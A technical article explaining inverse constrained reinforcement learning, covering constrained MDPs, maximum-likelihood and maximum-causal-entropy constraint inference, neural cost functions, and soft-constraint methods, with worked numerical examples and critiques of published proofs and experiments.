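# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning with learned neural cost functions

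## Inferring a constraint from what an expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer unwritten rules from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that an agent collects at each step, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. ICRL also starts from a reward, but adds recordings of an expert who collects less of it than they could. It then looks for a constraint that would explain the shortfall. Driving is the usual example, because drivers follow many rules that nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as how much room to leave on a wet motorway.

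*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, the lower one is shorter, and the reward favors getting there quickly. A lion sits on the lower bridge in the real world but not in the simulator, so an agent trained in the simulator learns to take the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper one. Anyone who knows the reward and sees the expert take the longer route can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

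The expert's detour alone doesn't show that the route it avoided is forbidden. The expert might be clumsy, or might like the view from the upper bridge. To infer a constraint, the learner also needs some account of how competent the expert is and some confidence that the reward is correct.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. It collects a reward r(s,a) and incurs a cost c(s,a), which is never negative. A reward or cost that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and Jᶜ(π) for its expected total cost. The agent's problem is then to

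maximise J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget. If ε is zero the constraint is hard, and the policy may never enter a state-action pair that has a positive cost. If ε is positive the constraint is soft: some runs may go over the budget so long as the average stays within it. Suppose a one-step problem has a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action with reward 0 and cost 0. With a budget of 0.3 the best policy takes the risky action 30 per cent of the time. It has to randomise, because the only deterministic policy within the budget is the one that always plays safe and earns nothing.

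It often helps to describe a policy by where it goes. The occupancy measure

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the frequencies add up to 1 over an endless run. The expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s,a)c(s,a) over all pairs, divided by (1 − γ), and the expected reward has the same form. So a problem that is badly non-convex in the policy becomes linear in ρ.

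This linearity justifies the standard way of solving CMDPs, which turns the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(Jᶜ(π) − ε).

For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the dual problem, which optimises over λ, has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Their proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. A hard constraint has a budget of zero, so it fails the second condition because no policy can have a negative cost. Anwar and colleagues want hard constraints but train with a very small positive budget because a network's cost output never reaches exactly zero.

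In practice, λ has to change during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) updates the policy on a fast timescale and λ on a slow one, raising λ while the cost exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise. The paper compares this method with fixed penalties on six simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque under 25 per cent. A fixed λ of 0.1 left the swimming robot at 32.8 per cent. The same λ brought the running "half-cheetah" down to 13.87 per cent, but its reward fell to −0.4. When λ was adjusted during training, the swimming robot ended at 24 per cent with a reward of 72.7, and the half-cheetah ended slightly over the limit at 26.7 per cent with a reward of 1,547.1. Stating a budget is more practical than choosing a fixed λ because the right value differs from task to task and is hard to guess.

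### What the learner gets and what it looks for

In ICRL, the CMDP's cost function c is unknown. Anwar and colleagues give the learner the expert's trajectories, the budget, and everything in the CMDP except c. The learner must find a cost function under which an optimal policy would produce the expert's trajectories.

"Everything except the cost" usually means a simulator, in which the learner can try out policies without having formulas for the transition probabilities. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this to distinguish ICRL from constrained inverse optimal control, an older approach from control theory. That approach plugs the demonstrations into the mathematical conditions that any locally optimal trajectory must satisfy, and solves for the constraint. It needs little data, but it typically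 requires known equations of motion and a constraint of known shape. ICRL can work without either, but it needs many trial runs, during which the agent may break the constraint it is trying to learn. Offline versions replace the simulator with a fixed dataset, although the main offline method still needs recordings of behaviour that may be unsafe.

Most ICRL methods alternate between two steps (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In the forward step, the learner trains a policy to maximise reward under its current estimate of the cost. In the constraint step, it compares that policy with the expert and raises the cost where the policy goes and the expert doesn't. In the bridge example, the first forward step produces a policy that crosses the lower bridge, the constraint step raises the cost of crossing it, and the next forward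 step produces a policy that crosses the upper bridge.

### Why the reward is taken as known

If the reward and the constraint were both unknown, the learner could not distinguish an expert who dislikes the lower bridge from one who is not allowed to use it. Liu and colleagues give this as the main reason for fixing the reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, and fixing one makes the other easier to identify. Anwar and colleagues add that, in practice, most tasks amount to doing one thing while avoiding various others, and the first part is usually easy to write as a simple reward.

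Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, argue that it is often unrealistic to assume the experts' rewards are known. For example, drivers on the same road share the traffic rules but have different destinations and styles, and nobody can write down each driver's reward. Their method doesn't need the rewards because it relies on the fact that any mixture of safe policies is also safe. It permits only behaviour whose average features match those of some mixture of the demonstrations. The result is guaranteed to be safe but can be very cautious when the demonstrations are few or alike. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, address the same difficulty by inferring the shared constraints together with each expert's preferences.

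The objection seems right for driving and less pressing for a robot arm with one stated job. In either case, an error in the reward causes an error in the inferred constraint. If the reward leaves out that drivers dislike paying tolls, the learner will wrongly infer that toll roads are forbidden.

ICRL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a better-known problem that assumes no constraint and looks for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. One could use IRL here and learn a penalty for the lower bridge instead of a ban. Liu and colleagues show that the two can lead to different behaviour when the reward changes. Suppose the shortest path earns 10, the second shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.1 on the shortest path explains this as well as a ban does. If the second path's reward then drops to 8.8, the shortest path is still worth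 8.9 after the penalty, so an agent with the penalty takes it, while an agent with the ban still avoids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that learning a single reward is more stable.

Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs with soft constraints, every reward that IRL could return also has unsafe optimal policies. In the one-step example above, a 30–70 mixture of the risky and the safe action is optimal without a constraint only if the reward is the same for both actions, and then always taking the risky one is optimal too. This can't happen with a hard constraint, which only removes actions and leaves an ordinary decision problem.

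A third option is behaviour cloning, which skips both reward and constraint and trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. Small prediction errors take the agent into states that the expert never visited, where its next errors are larger. The learned policy is also hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics, such as one where the upper bridge that the expert crossed is closed.

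### The maximum-entropy model

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bridge argument into a calculation. They took over a model of a noisily competent expert that Ziebart and colleagues had introduced for IRL in 2008. Under this maximum-entropy model the probability that the expert follows a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if the constraints allow τ, and 0 otherwise.

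Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, or return, and Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all allowed trajectories. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the scale of the reward, so it drops out of the formulas, but multiplying the reward by ten then means assuming a more careful expert. The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain.

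Suppose a problem has only two paths to the goal, a short one with return −4 and the expert's longer one with return −6. Without a constraint, Z = e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0208, and the expert's path has probability e⁻⁶/Z ≈ 0.119. If a constraint forbids the short path, the expert's path has probability 1. Ten independent demonstrations of the long path therefore have a log-likelihood of 10 × ln 0.119 ≈ −21.3 without the constraint and 0 with it, so the constraint makes the data more than a billion times as probable.

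Under this model, a habit can look like a constraint. If the two paths had tied at −6, an unconstrained expert would split evenly between them, so forbidding one would still have raised the log-likelihood of ten trips over the other from −6.9 to 0. And if even one of the ten demonstrations had used the short path, forbidding it would have given the whole set probability zero. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can therefore learn only constraints that every demonstration respects.

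### Adding one constraint at a time

In general, for N demonstrations and a set C of forbidden state-action pairs, the likelihood is the product of exp(r(τ)) over the demonstrations, divided by Z(C) to the power N, provided that C rules out none of them. The learner knows the reward, so the numerator is fixed and only Z(C) can change. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C), which is the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model without forbidding anything the expert did.

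Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large constraint sets, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. They settled on a greedy search over minimal constraints, each of which bans a single state, action or feature of the environment. Each round goes as follows:

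1. Compute the maximum-entropy policy under the constraints found so far.
2. Calculate, for each candidate, the share of that policy's trajectories that would run into it at any point.
3. Discard the candidates that some demonstration runs into, and add the one with the largest share among the rest.
4. Measure how much closer the model's distribution over trajectories has moved to the demonstrations, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and stop without adding the candidate if the gain is no larger than a threshold.

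Adding a third path to the two-path problem, with return −12, illustrates the stopping rule. The expert never takes this path either. The first round forbids the short path, which held about 88 per cent of the probability, and the KL divergence falls from 2.13 to 0.0025. Forbidding the third path could remove at most the remaining 0.0025, far below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the search stops. The method therefore forbids only what the expert would have been likely to do without the constraint. After any number of rounds, the greedily chosen constraints are guaranteed to cover at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same number of constraints would cover.

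The first test was a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent could move in eight directions and the reward favoured short routes. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the search recovered constraints of all three kinds. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because hardly any sensible route to the goal would have used that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model overfit, matching the data closely but inferring many false constraints.

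In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The search found an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, enough to make the others unlikely to be visited, and also marked three squares that were free. Scobee and Sastry had learned the reward by IRL from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. A "known" reward can thus be one learned earlier, when the constraint was absent, which weakens Lindner's objection in settings where such a before-and-after comparison exists.

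More demonstrations of the same task would not have settled the question about the diagonal move. Several constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well, and an expert pursuing one goal gives no evidence about places far out of the way. Demonstrations of different tasks narrow the set of possible constraints.

### From a table to a function

The greedy search needs a finite list of states and actions, along with transition probabilities to work out which trajectories would violate each candidate constraint. But positions, speeds and motor torques are continuous. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) divided them into cells and tested the approach on simulated pendulums. For a pendulum described by its angle and angular velocity, they used between 100 and 1,600 cells and looked for the constraint among 100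 candidate regions. With a suitable time step, nine demonstrations were enough to place the true region among the five most likely. Using more than 400 cells improved the results little.

So a coarse grid can be good enough, but the table grows quickly with each added state variable. Stocking and colleagues modeled a pendulum that could also change its length, which has four state variables. They used ten cells each for angle and length but only five each for the two velocities. This gave 2,500 states and, with 15 actions, 37,500 state-action pairs, which took about five minutes on one processor core. At ten cells per variable, a robot with twelve state variables would need a trillion cells, not counting actions, and the search must go through the whole table again for every constraint it adds.

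Refining the grid indefinitely doesn't help either, because any single state-action pair in a continuous space has probability zero. Forbidding it leaves Z unchanged, so the greedy search has no basis for choosing between pairs. The learned constraint has to generalize from the pairs seen to nearby ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore replaced the table with a neural network that represents a feasibility function φ(s,a), whose values range from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed), and defined the cost as c = 1 − φ. They trained the network by gradient ascent on the same likelihood.

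## The first neural method: a classifier trained by maximum likelihood

One can read the network's output φ(s,a) as the probability that action a is allowed in state s. For a whole trajectory, Anwar and colleagues multiply the outputs at all its steps:

φ(τ) = φ(s₁,a₁) × φ(s₂,a₂) × … × φ(s_T,a_T).

One factor near 0 is enough to rule out a trajectory, just as one forbidden step was in the greedy search. Each factor depends only on the current state and action, so the method can't learn a rule about history, such as never crossing the same bridge twice, unless the state records which bridges have been crossed.

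### The gradient of the likelihood

Anwar and colleagues keep Scobee and Sastry's formula for the probability of a trajectory, but replace its yes-or-no test of whether the constraints allow the trajectory by φ(τ):

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) over all trajectories. The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log φ(τᵢ)] − log Z.

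The reward term doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. Maximising log φ(τᵢ) pushes the network to allow everything the expert did, while maximising −log Z pushes it to forbid as much as possible, because Z grows with every trajectory that φ allows.

Nobody can add up Z for a robot, since it covers every possible trajectory. Its gradient is easier. The gradient of φ equals φ times the gradient of log φ, so

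∇log Z = Σ_τ [exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ) / Z] ∇log φ(τ).

The term in square brackets is P(τ), which makes the whole sum an average over trajectories drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇L = (average of ∇log φ(τ) over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇log φ(τ) over trajectories drawn from P).

To estimate the second average, the learner runs a policy in the simulator and records what it does.

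In the two-path problem, the short path has a return of −4 and the expert's long path has a return of −6. If the network currently outputs 0.5 for the short path and 1 for the long one, and β = 1, then the short path has weight 0.5 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.00916 and the long path has weight e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.00248. The model therefore takes the short path with probability 0.787. The expert never takes it, so the derivative of L with respect to log φ on the short path is 0 − 0.787 = −0.787, and gradient ascent lowers φ there. The probability of taking the short path drops to 0.425 when φ reaches 0.1 and to 0.069 when φ reaches 0.01, so the gradient shrinks as the model comes to behave like the expert.

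### Matching visit counts

The same subtraction works for any problem in which φ is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The logarithm turns the product φ(τ) into a sum, in which each pair's log φ appears once for every visit. The derivative of L with respect to log φ(s,a) is then

(the expert's average number of visits to (s,a)) − (the policy's average number of visits to (s,a)).

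These counts are undiscounted. Liu and colleagues raise the factor for step t to the power γᵗ, which turns the difference in counts into a difference in occupancy measures, up to the constant 1/(1 − γ).

If the policy visits a pair more often than the expert does, φ falls there until the two counts agree. If the expert visits it more often, φ rises but stops at 1, even if the derivative is still positive. A cost can only discourage visits, so the policy may still visit pairs with φ = 1 less often than the expert does.

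When all trajectories have the same number of steps, this slack disappears, because both sets of visit counts add up to the same total. A policy that visits no pair more often than the expert must then visit every pair exactly as often. The learner matches the expert's counts by lowering φ on the alternatives. Suppose the expert in the two-path problem takes the short path on 95 trips out of 100, while the unconstrained model takes it on only 88. The network can't make the short path more attractive, since φ is already 1 there. But the model takes the long path 12 per cent of the time and the expert only 5 per cent, so φ on the long path falls to about 0.39, where the two rates match. Maximum likelihood has partly banned a path that has nothing wrong with it, because the expert chooses the short path more consistently than β = 1 implies.

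According to Liu and colleagues, Peng and Billard objected in 2024 that the update raises φ wherever the expert goes and lowers it wherever the policy goes, although the two sets overlap. If φ is a table and the averages are exact, the changes to a shared pair cancel once the counts match. In practice φ is a network and the averages come from a limited number of runs, so the changes can conflict, which slows training and can leave safe states marked as forbidden. Peng and Billard's alternative first identifies states that are reliably infeasible, then trains a classifier on those states and the expert's data.

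### Keeping the constraint small

Gradient ascent has no stopping rule like the greedy search's, so a flexible network can fit a handful of demonstrations by forbidding everything else. If the two-path problem has a third path with return −12, the model takes that path with probability 0.0025 once φ has fallen to zero on the short path. The derivative on the third path is −0.0025, so φ keeps falling there, though very slowly.

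Anwar and colleagues instead subtract a sparsity penalty of δ|1 − φ(τ)| for each trajectory, both the expert's and the policy's. The constant δ lies between 0 and 1, and they used 0.5 or 0.6. The penalty pushes φ towards 1, so that the network forbids only what is necessary to explain the data.

How much this helps depends on whether the expert ever uses the path. Suppose we average the penalty separately over the demonstrations and the policy's runs, then add the two averages. For the careful expert who takes the long path 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood pushes log φ on that path down with a derivative of −0.069 when φ = 1. With δ = 0.5, the penalty contributes +0.085, which is enough to keep the path fully allowed. For the expert who never takes the short path, the penalty contributes +0.197 at φ = 0.5 against the likelihood's −0.787, so φ still falls. When δ is below 1, the penalty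 can slow the fall on a path the expert never takes, but it can't stop it.

So the penalty protects behaviour that the expert shows occasionally, but it gives much less protection to harmless behaviour that the expert never shows. It also applies only to trajectories that the expert or the policy has produced, so elsewhere φ depends on how the network generalises.

### The training loop

For the forward step, Anwar and colleagues use the Lagrangian method of Tessler and colleagues with the learned cost c = 1 − φ. The problem is

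min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J(π) + (1/β) H(π) − λ(Jᶜ(π) − ε),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its behaviour is. The entropy term is there because the maximum-entropy model describes an expert who spreads probability over many good trajectories, whereas an ordinary reward-maximiser would settle on the best one. They train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update.

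The full procedure starts from random networks and repeats the following steps:

1. Train the policy with PPO to maximise reward minus λ(1 − φ), adjusting λ along the way.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Update the network by gradient ascent, raising log φ along the expert's trajectories, lowering it along the policy's, and adding the gradient of the sparsity penalty.
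4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, then go back to step 1 with the new φ.

Because training the policy is the slow part, Anwar and colleagues update φ several times for each forward step. After the first update, the policy no longer matches the network, so they reweight its trajectories to correct for the difference and stop updating φ early if it has changed too much.

### Tests on a grid and two robots

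The first test was about reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. In LapGridWorld, an agent moves clockwise or anticlockwise around a track on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to drive clockwise laps. The nominal policy steps back and forth on a single dollar tile and earns more than the expert, who drives the laps. The learner had one demonstration of 200 steps.

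The other two tests used simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 18 state variables and 6 action variables, and the four-legged Ant has 113 and 8. Anwar and colleagues changed the rewards so that they increased with distance in any direction. Moving backwards is easier for both robots, so they forbade every state with x < −3, where x is the position along the track. There were 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 45 of 500 steps for Ant. The constraint networks were small, with one hidden layer of 20 units for HalfCheetah and two layers of 40 for Ant.

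The paper compares ICRL with two baselines:

- The binary classifier learns to tell the nominal policy's trajectories from the expert's, and its output then serves as φ in the same Lagrangian forward step.
- The other baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a network called the discriminator keeps learning to tell the expert from the current policy while the policy learns to fool it. Since the reward is known here, the policy maximises r + log φ, where φ is the discriminator's output.

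Anwar and colleagues ran each method with 5 random seeds on LapGridWorld and 10 on each robot. They measured reward in an environment that ended the episode at the first violation, and violations per step in the simulator, where the episode continued after a violation. ICRL reached the expert's level in all three tasks. The GAIL-style baseline did equally well, and the binary classifier did much worse.

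The classifier probably failed because it was never trained on trajectories from the updated policy. It learns which behaviour distinguishes the nominal policy from the expert, but once that behaviour has a high cost, the policy may switch to another forbidden behaviour that was absent from the training data. Both ICRL and the GAIL-style baseline collect new trajectories after each change of policy.

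The tie with GAIL is harder to interpret, because the experiment measures the policy and not φ. Many different cost functions can produce the same policy in the training task. For example, GAIL doesn't train its discriminator to output 1 on all allowed pairs, and its best output is 0.5 on pairs that the policy and the expert visit equally often. The two methods did give different results when Anwar and colleagues reused the learned φ for other robots.

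These tasks were also favourable cases for constraint inference. In each one, the reward strongly favoured the forbidden behaviour, so an expert's avoidance of it was about as clear evidence of a constraint as a demonstration can give. For the robots, the whole constraint was a threshold on one coordinate. Training the Ant network to find that coordinate among more than a hundred inputs is impressive, and the greedy search couldn't have attempted it, but most unwritten rules of driving are more complicated than a single threshold.

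### Where the forward step departs from the likelihood

The gradient calls for trajectories with probability proportional to exp(β r(τ)) φ(τ). The forward step produces something slightly different. When outcomes are certain and λ is fixed, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy minus penalty follows a trajectory with probability proportional to

exp(β r(τ) − βλ Σₜ (1 − φ(sₜ,aₜ))),

leaving discounting aside. For this to equal the distribution in the gradient at every step, −log φ would have to equal βλ(1 − φ). Both sides are zero when φ = 1. When φ = 0, the left side is infinite and the right side is only βλ. The two distributions therefore agree if the network outputs nothing but zeros and ones and λ is unlimited. In between, they agree only if λ happens to have the right value.

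In the two-path problem with φ = 0.5 and β = 1, the right value of λ is 1.39, but the forward step chooses λ to meet the budget. With a budget of 0.01, λ has to rise to about 11.8, which makes the policy take the short path only 2 per cent of the time. Because this policy already behaves almost like the expert, the constraint step estimates the derivative as −0.02, when the likelihood's true derivative is −0.787. The estimate has the right sign, so φ moves in the right direction, but so slowly that it can stay near 0.5 for a long time.

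Anwar and colleagues give a proof in their appendix that the forward step recovers the maximum-entropy distribution. They set λ separately for each trajectory, to zero if its cost is within the budget and to infinity if it isn't. The actual forward step has a single λ for the whole policy, because the budget limits the average cost. Even with a separate λ for each trajectory, the result is exp(β r(τ)) multiplied not by φ(τ) but by 1 if the trajectory is within the budget and 0 if it isn't. The proof therefore supports the method in the limit where the network has already learned a hard constraint, but not during training, when most outputs lie between 0 and 1.

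The reported settings add to the doubt, because they list the small positive budget as 0.0 for every task, which could be rounding, and the entropy weight 1/β as 0.0 too. Without an entropy term, the best policy in the two-path problem with φ = 0.5 always takes the short path while λ is below 4 and never takes it once λ is above 4. The estimated derivative would then jump from −1 to 0. PPO's policies start out random and narrow only gradually, which probably softens the jump in practice.

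In theory, defining the cost as −log φ fixes the mismatch. With βλ = 1, the penalised reward then gives exactly the distribution that the gradient requires. Liu and colleagues write the method this way in their survey, and the GAIL-style baseline has the same form, with a policy that maximises r + log φ. Since ICRL reached expert level with the mismatched penalty, the mismatch evidently did not harm the policies in those three tasks. However, it means that the trained φ need not be the maximum-likelihood one and that its values can't be read as probabilities.

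### When actions have uncertain outcomes

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the maximum-entropy model's assumption that outcomes are certain. When they aren't, the error can be large. Suppose that one route has a certain return of −4, while another crosses a frozen lake and returns −1 if the ice holds and −11 if it breaks. If both outcomes are equally likely, the lake route's average return is −6, so a sensible expert usually takes the certain route.

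With β = 1 and each trajectory also weighted by the chance of its outcome, the maximum-entropy model gives the lucky crossing a weight of 0.5 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184 and the certain route a weight of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. It therefore predicts that the expert will cross the ice 91 per cent of the time, as though the expert could choose to be lucky. If the expert takes the certain route ten times in a row, forbidding the ice raises the log-likelihood by 24, so the learner infers that the ice is forbidden when the expert was only being cautious.

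The standard remedy is to count only the randomness that the agent controls. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) splits a trajectory's entropy into a part from the environment's random transitions and a part from the agent's choices given what it knows at the time. The second part is the causal entropy. A learner that maximises the total instead gets what *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy" from the environment, and may seek out unpredictable places for that reason alone. Under the causal model, the expert compares the average returns, −6 and −4, and crosses the ice 12 per cent of the time. Ten trips along the certain route then raise the log-likelihood of a ban by only 1.3.

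McPherson and colleagues had applied causal entropy to constraint inference in 2021, but their running time grew with the cube of the number of states. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous states and actions. They describe behaviour by features f(s,a), which are never negative, and look for the policy that maximises reward plus causal entropy without showing more of any feature than the expert does. (The inequality as printed has the difference the other way round, but the updates penalise the policy's excess.) For an entropy weight of 1, the solution is

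π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·f(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the state, and s′ is the next state. The exponentials apply only to the agent's choice among actions. The expectation E[V(s′)] averages over random transitions, weighting the value of each possible next state by its probability, so good outcomes get no extra weight.

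The learned cost is λ·f, with one multiplier for each feature. After each forward step, Baert and colleagues raise the multiplier of each feature that the policy shows more than the expert does and lower the multiplier of each feature that it shows less, but never below zero. This is one-sided matching again, with a lower limit of zero on λ replacing the upper limit on φ. For complex problems, they replace the fixed features with a neural network trained together with the multipliers. They prove that the procedure converges when there are finitely many states and actions and the features are fixed, but the proof doesn't cover the neural version.

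Their clearest test is a grid where, with some probability, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action. Averaged over 5 seeds, their method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations as that probability rose. The method of Anwar and colleagues degraded when the randomness became large. The GAIL-style baseline, which had tied with ICRL in the 2021 tests, collected the most reward and committed the most violations. These results fit the causal argument. Random moves in the demonstrations may also contribute, because they can push even a careful expert onto a forbidden cell, which a model with hard constraints must then treat as allowed.

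Baert and colleagues also ran 10 seeds on each of the robot and motorway tasks from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). On the motorway, where other cars behave unpredictably, their method did much better than the alternatives. Some motorway episodes begin with a violation, so even an expert trained on the true constraint could not reduce violations to zero. On the robot tasks, their method earned more reward with fewer violations than the alternatives for the half-cheetah, walker and inverted pendulum, and performed about the same for the ant.

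The robot results can't be due to causal entropy, however, because the simulated robots are deterministic, and without randomness in the environment causal and ordinary entropy are the same. Something else in the method must account for the gain, and the paper's ablations suggest two candidates, pre-training and the entropy weight. Before learning any cost, Baert and colleagues train the feature network to compress and reconstruct data from the expert and the nominal policy. Without this stage, the half-cheetah's reward was 3,609, against 4,085 in the best run with it. The swimming robot violated its constraint on 33 per cent of steps with an entropy weight of 0.00001, on 0.2 per cent with 0.0001, and on 12 per cent with 0.001. When results are this sensitive to one setting, a comparison between two ICRL methods may depend as much on how carefully each was tuned as on which likelihood it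 maximises.

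## Learning soft constraints that the expert sometimes incurs

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) motivates soft constraints with the example of a good driver, who may break the speed limit in an emergency. Demonstrations can also contain violations caused by bad luck, as when a careful driver slides over the line on a slippery road.

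Suppose going through a certain cell earns a reward of 1 and going round it earns 0. The nominal policy enters the cell in every episode, and the expert enters it in 20 per cent of episodes. Scobee and Sastry's search discards any constraint that some demonstration violates, so it learns no constraint on the cell. A neural learner with a budget of exactly zero can't match the expert either, because the best policy always enters the cell if its cost is zero, and no permitted policy ever enters it if its cost is positive. If the cell instead has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.2, the expert's expected cost of 0.2 is within the budget and the nominal policy's expected cost of 1 exceeds it. The best policy within this budget enters the cell 20 per cent of the time, as the expert does.

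Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) proposed what they believe is the first method for learning a soft constraint that limits expected total cost, in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*. By their account, Glazier's approach learns a penalty that makes costly trajectories less likely, but it sets no budget and handles only discrete states and actions. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "soft" differently. There, φ for a soft constraint is the probability that a trajectory counts as feasible, which expresses doubt about a single trajectory rather than a limit on an average.

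### Two alternating problems

The method starts with an empty collection of policies Π and alternates between two problems:

1. Forward step: find the policy π that maximises J(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ ε, and add it to Π.
2. Constraint step: find the cost function c that maximises the smallest Jᶜ(π) among the policies in Π, subject to Jᶜ(π_E) ≤ ε, where π_E is the expert's policy.

The constraint step finds the past policy with the lowest expected cost and raises that cost as far as the expert's budget permits. In the example, the first forward step has no cost constraint, so it produces a policy that always enters the cell. The constraint step can then raise the cell's cost to 1, which brings the expert's expected cost to 0.2. The next forward step produces the expert's policy.

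The learner keeps its old policies because a cost function that rules out only the latest one may allow an earlier one again. Without the stored policies, training on one of the test grids diverged or cycled.

This method assumes the demonstrations are optimal, whereas the maximum-likelihood methods model a noisy expert. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given a suboptimal expert, it would learn a different constraint under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

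### What the convergence proof guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert. They assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many policies, and that no other policy earns exactly the expert's expected reward.

The proof is short. Suppose the process stops at some other policy. That policy is within budget under the final cost function, so the last constraint step failed to push every past policy over the limit. But there is a cost function that would have succeeded:

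ĉ(s,a) = ε r(s,a) / J(π_E).

Under ĉ, a policy's total cost is proportional to its total reward, and the expert's total cost is exactly ε. The expert's policy was within budget at each forward step, but the learner found a policy with higher total reward each time. Every past policy therefore has a total cost above ε under ĉ, which is a contradiction.

In the 20 per cent example, J(π_E) = 0.2, so ĉ is 1 on the cell and 0 elsewhere, which happens to be correct. In general, ĉ only forbids earning more than the expert did. That rule is consistent with any demonstrations, including those of an expert who obeys quite different rules. So the theorem guarantees the expert's behaviour in the training task, but it doesn't determine which constraint the learner ends up with. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovering the true constraint.

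The uniqueness assumption is also stronger than it looks. If the example had a second shortcut worth 0.5, a policy that took it in 40 per cent of episodes would also earn 0.2. In his doctoral thesis, *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) drops the assumption and treats two policies as equivalent when they earn the same reward. His argument then establishes only equal reward, but his theorem still claims identical trajectories. He defends the finiteness assumption by arguing that computers store a policy's weights with limited precision. That is true, but in the worst case the learner then tries every policy a computer can represent.

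### Replacing the worst case with an average

Maximising a minimum over a growing set of policies is awkward for gradient methods. In practice Gaurav and colleagues replace the constraint step with a simpler problem:

maximise Jᶜ(π_mix) subject to Jᶜ(π_E) ≤ ε,

where π_mix is a weighted mixture of the past policies. They state the trade openly: the change avoids the difficult max-min problem but gives up the guarantee of reaching a policy equivalent to the expert's. Their defence is that raising the average usually raises the cost of every policy in the mixture, and that a policy left within the budget will usually be close to the expert's.

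An exception is easy to construct. Suppose there are two equally good shortcuts, X and Y, the expert takes each in 20 per cent of episodes, and the budget is 0.2. The expert stays within budget as long as the costs of X and Y add up to no more than 1. One past policy always takes X and another always takes Y. The max-min problem gives each shortcut a cost of 0.5, which puts both policies over budget. But if the mixture gives slightly more weight to the first policy, its average cost is highest when X costs 1 and Y costs 0. The policy that always takes Y then stays within budget, even though it behaves very differently from the expert.

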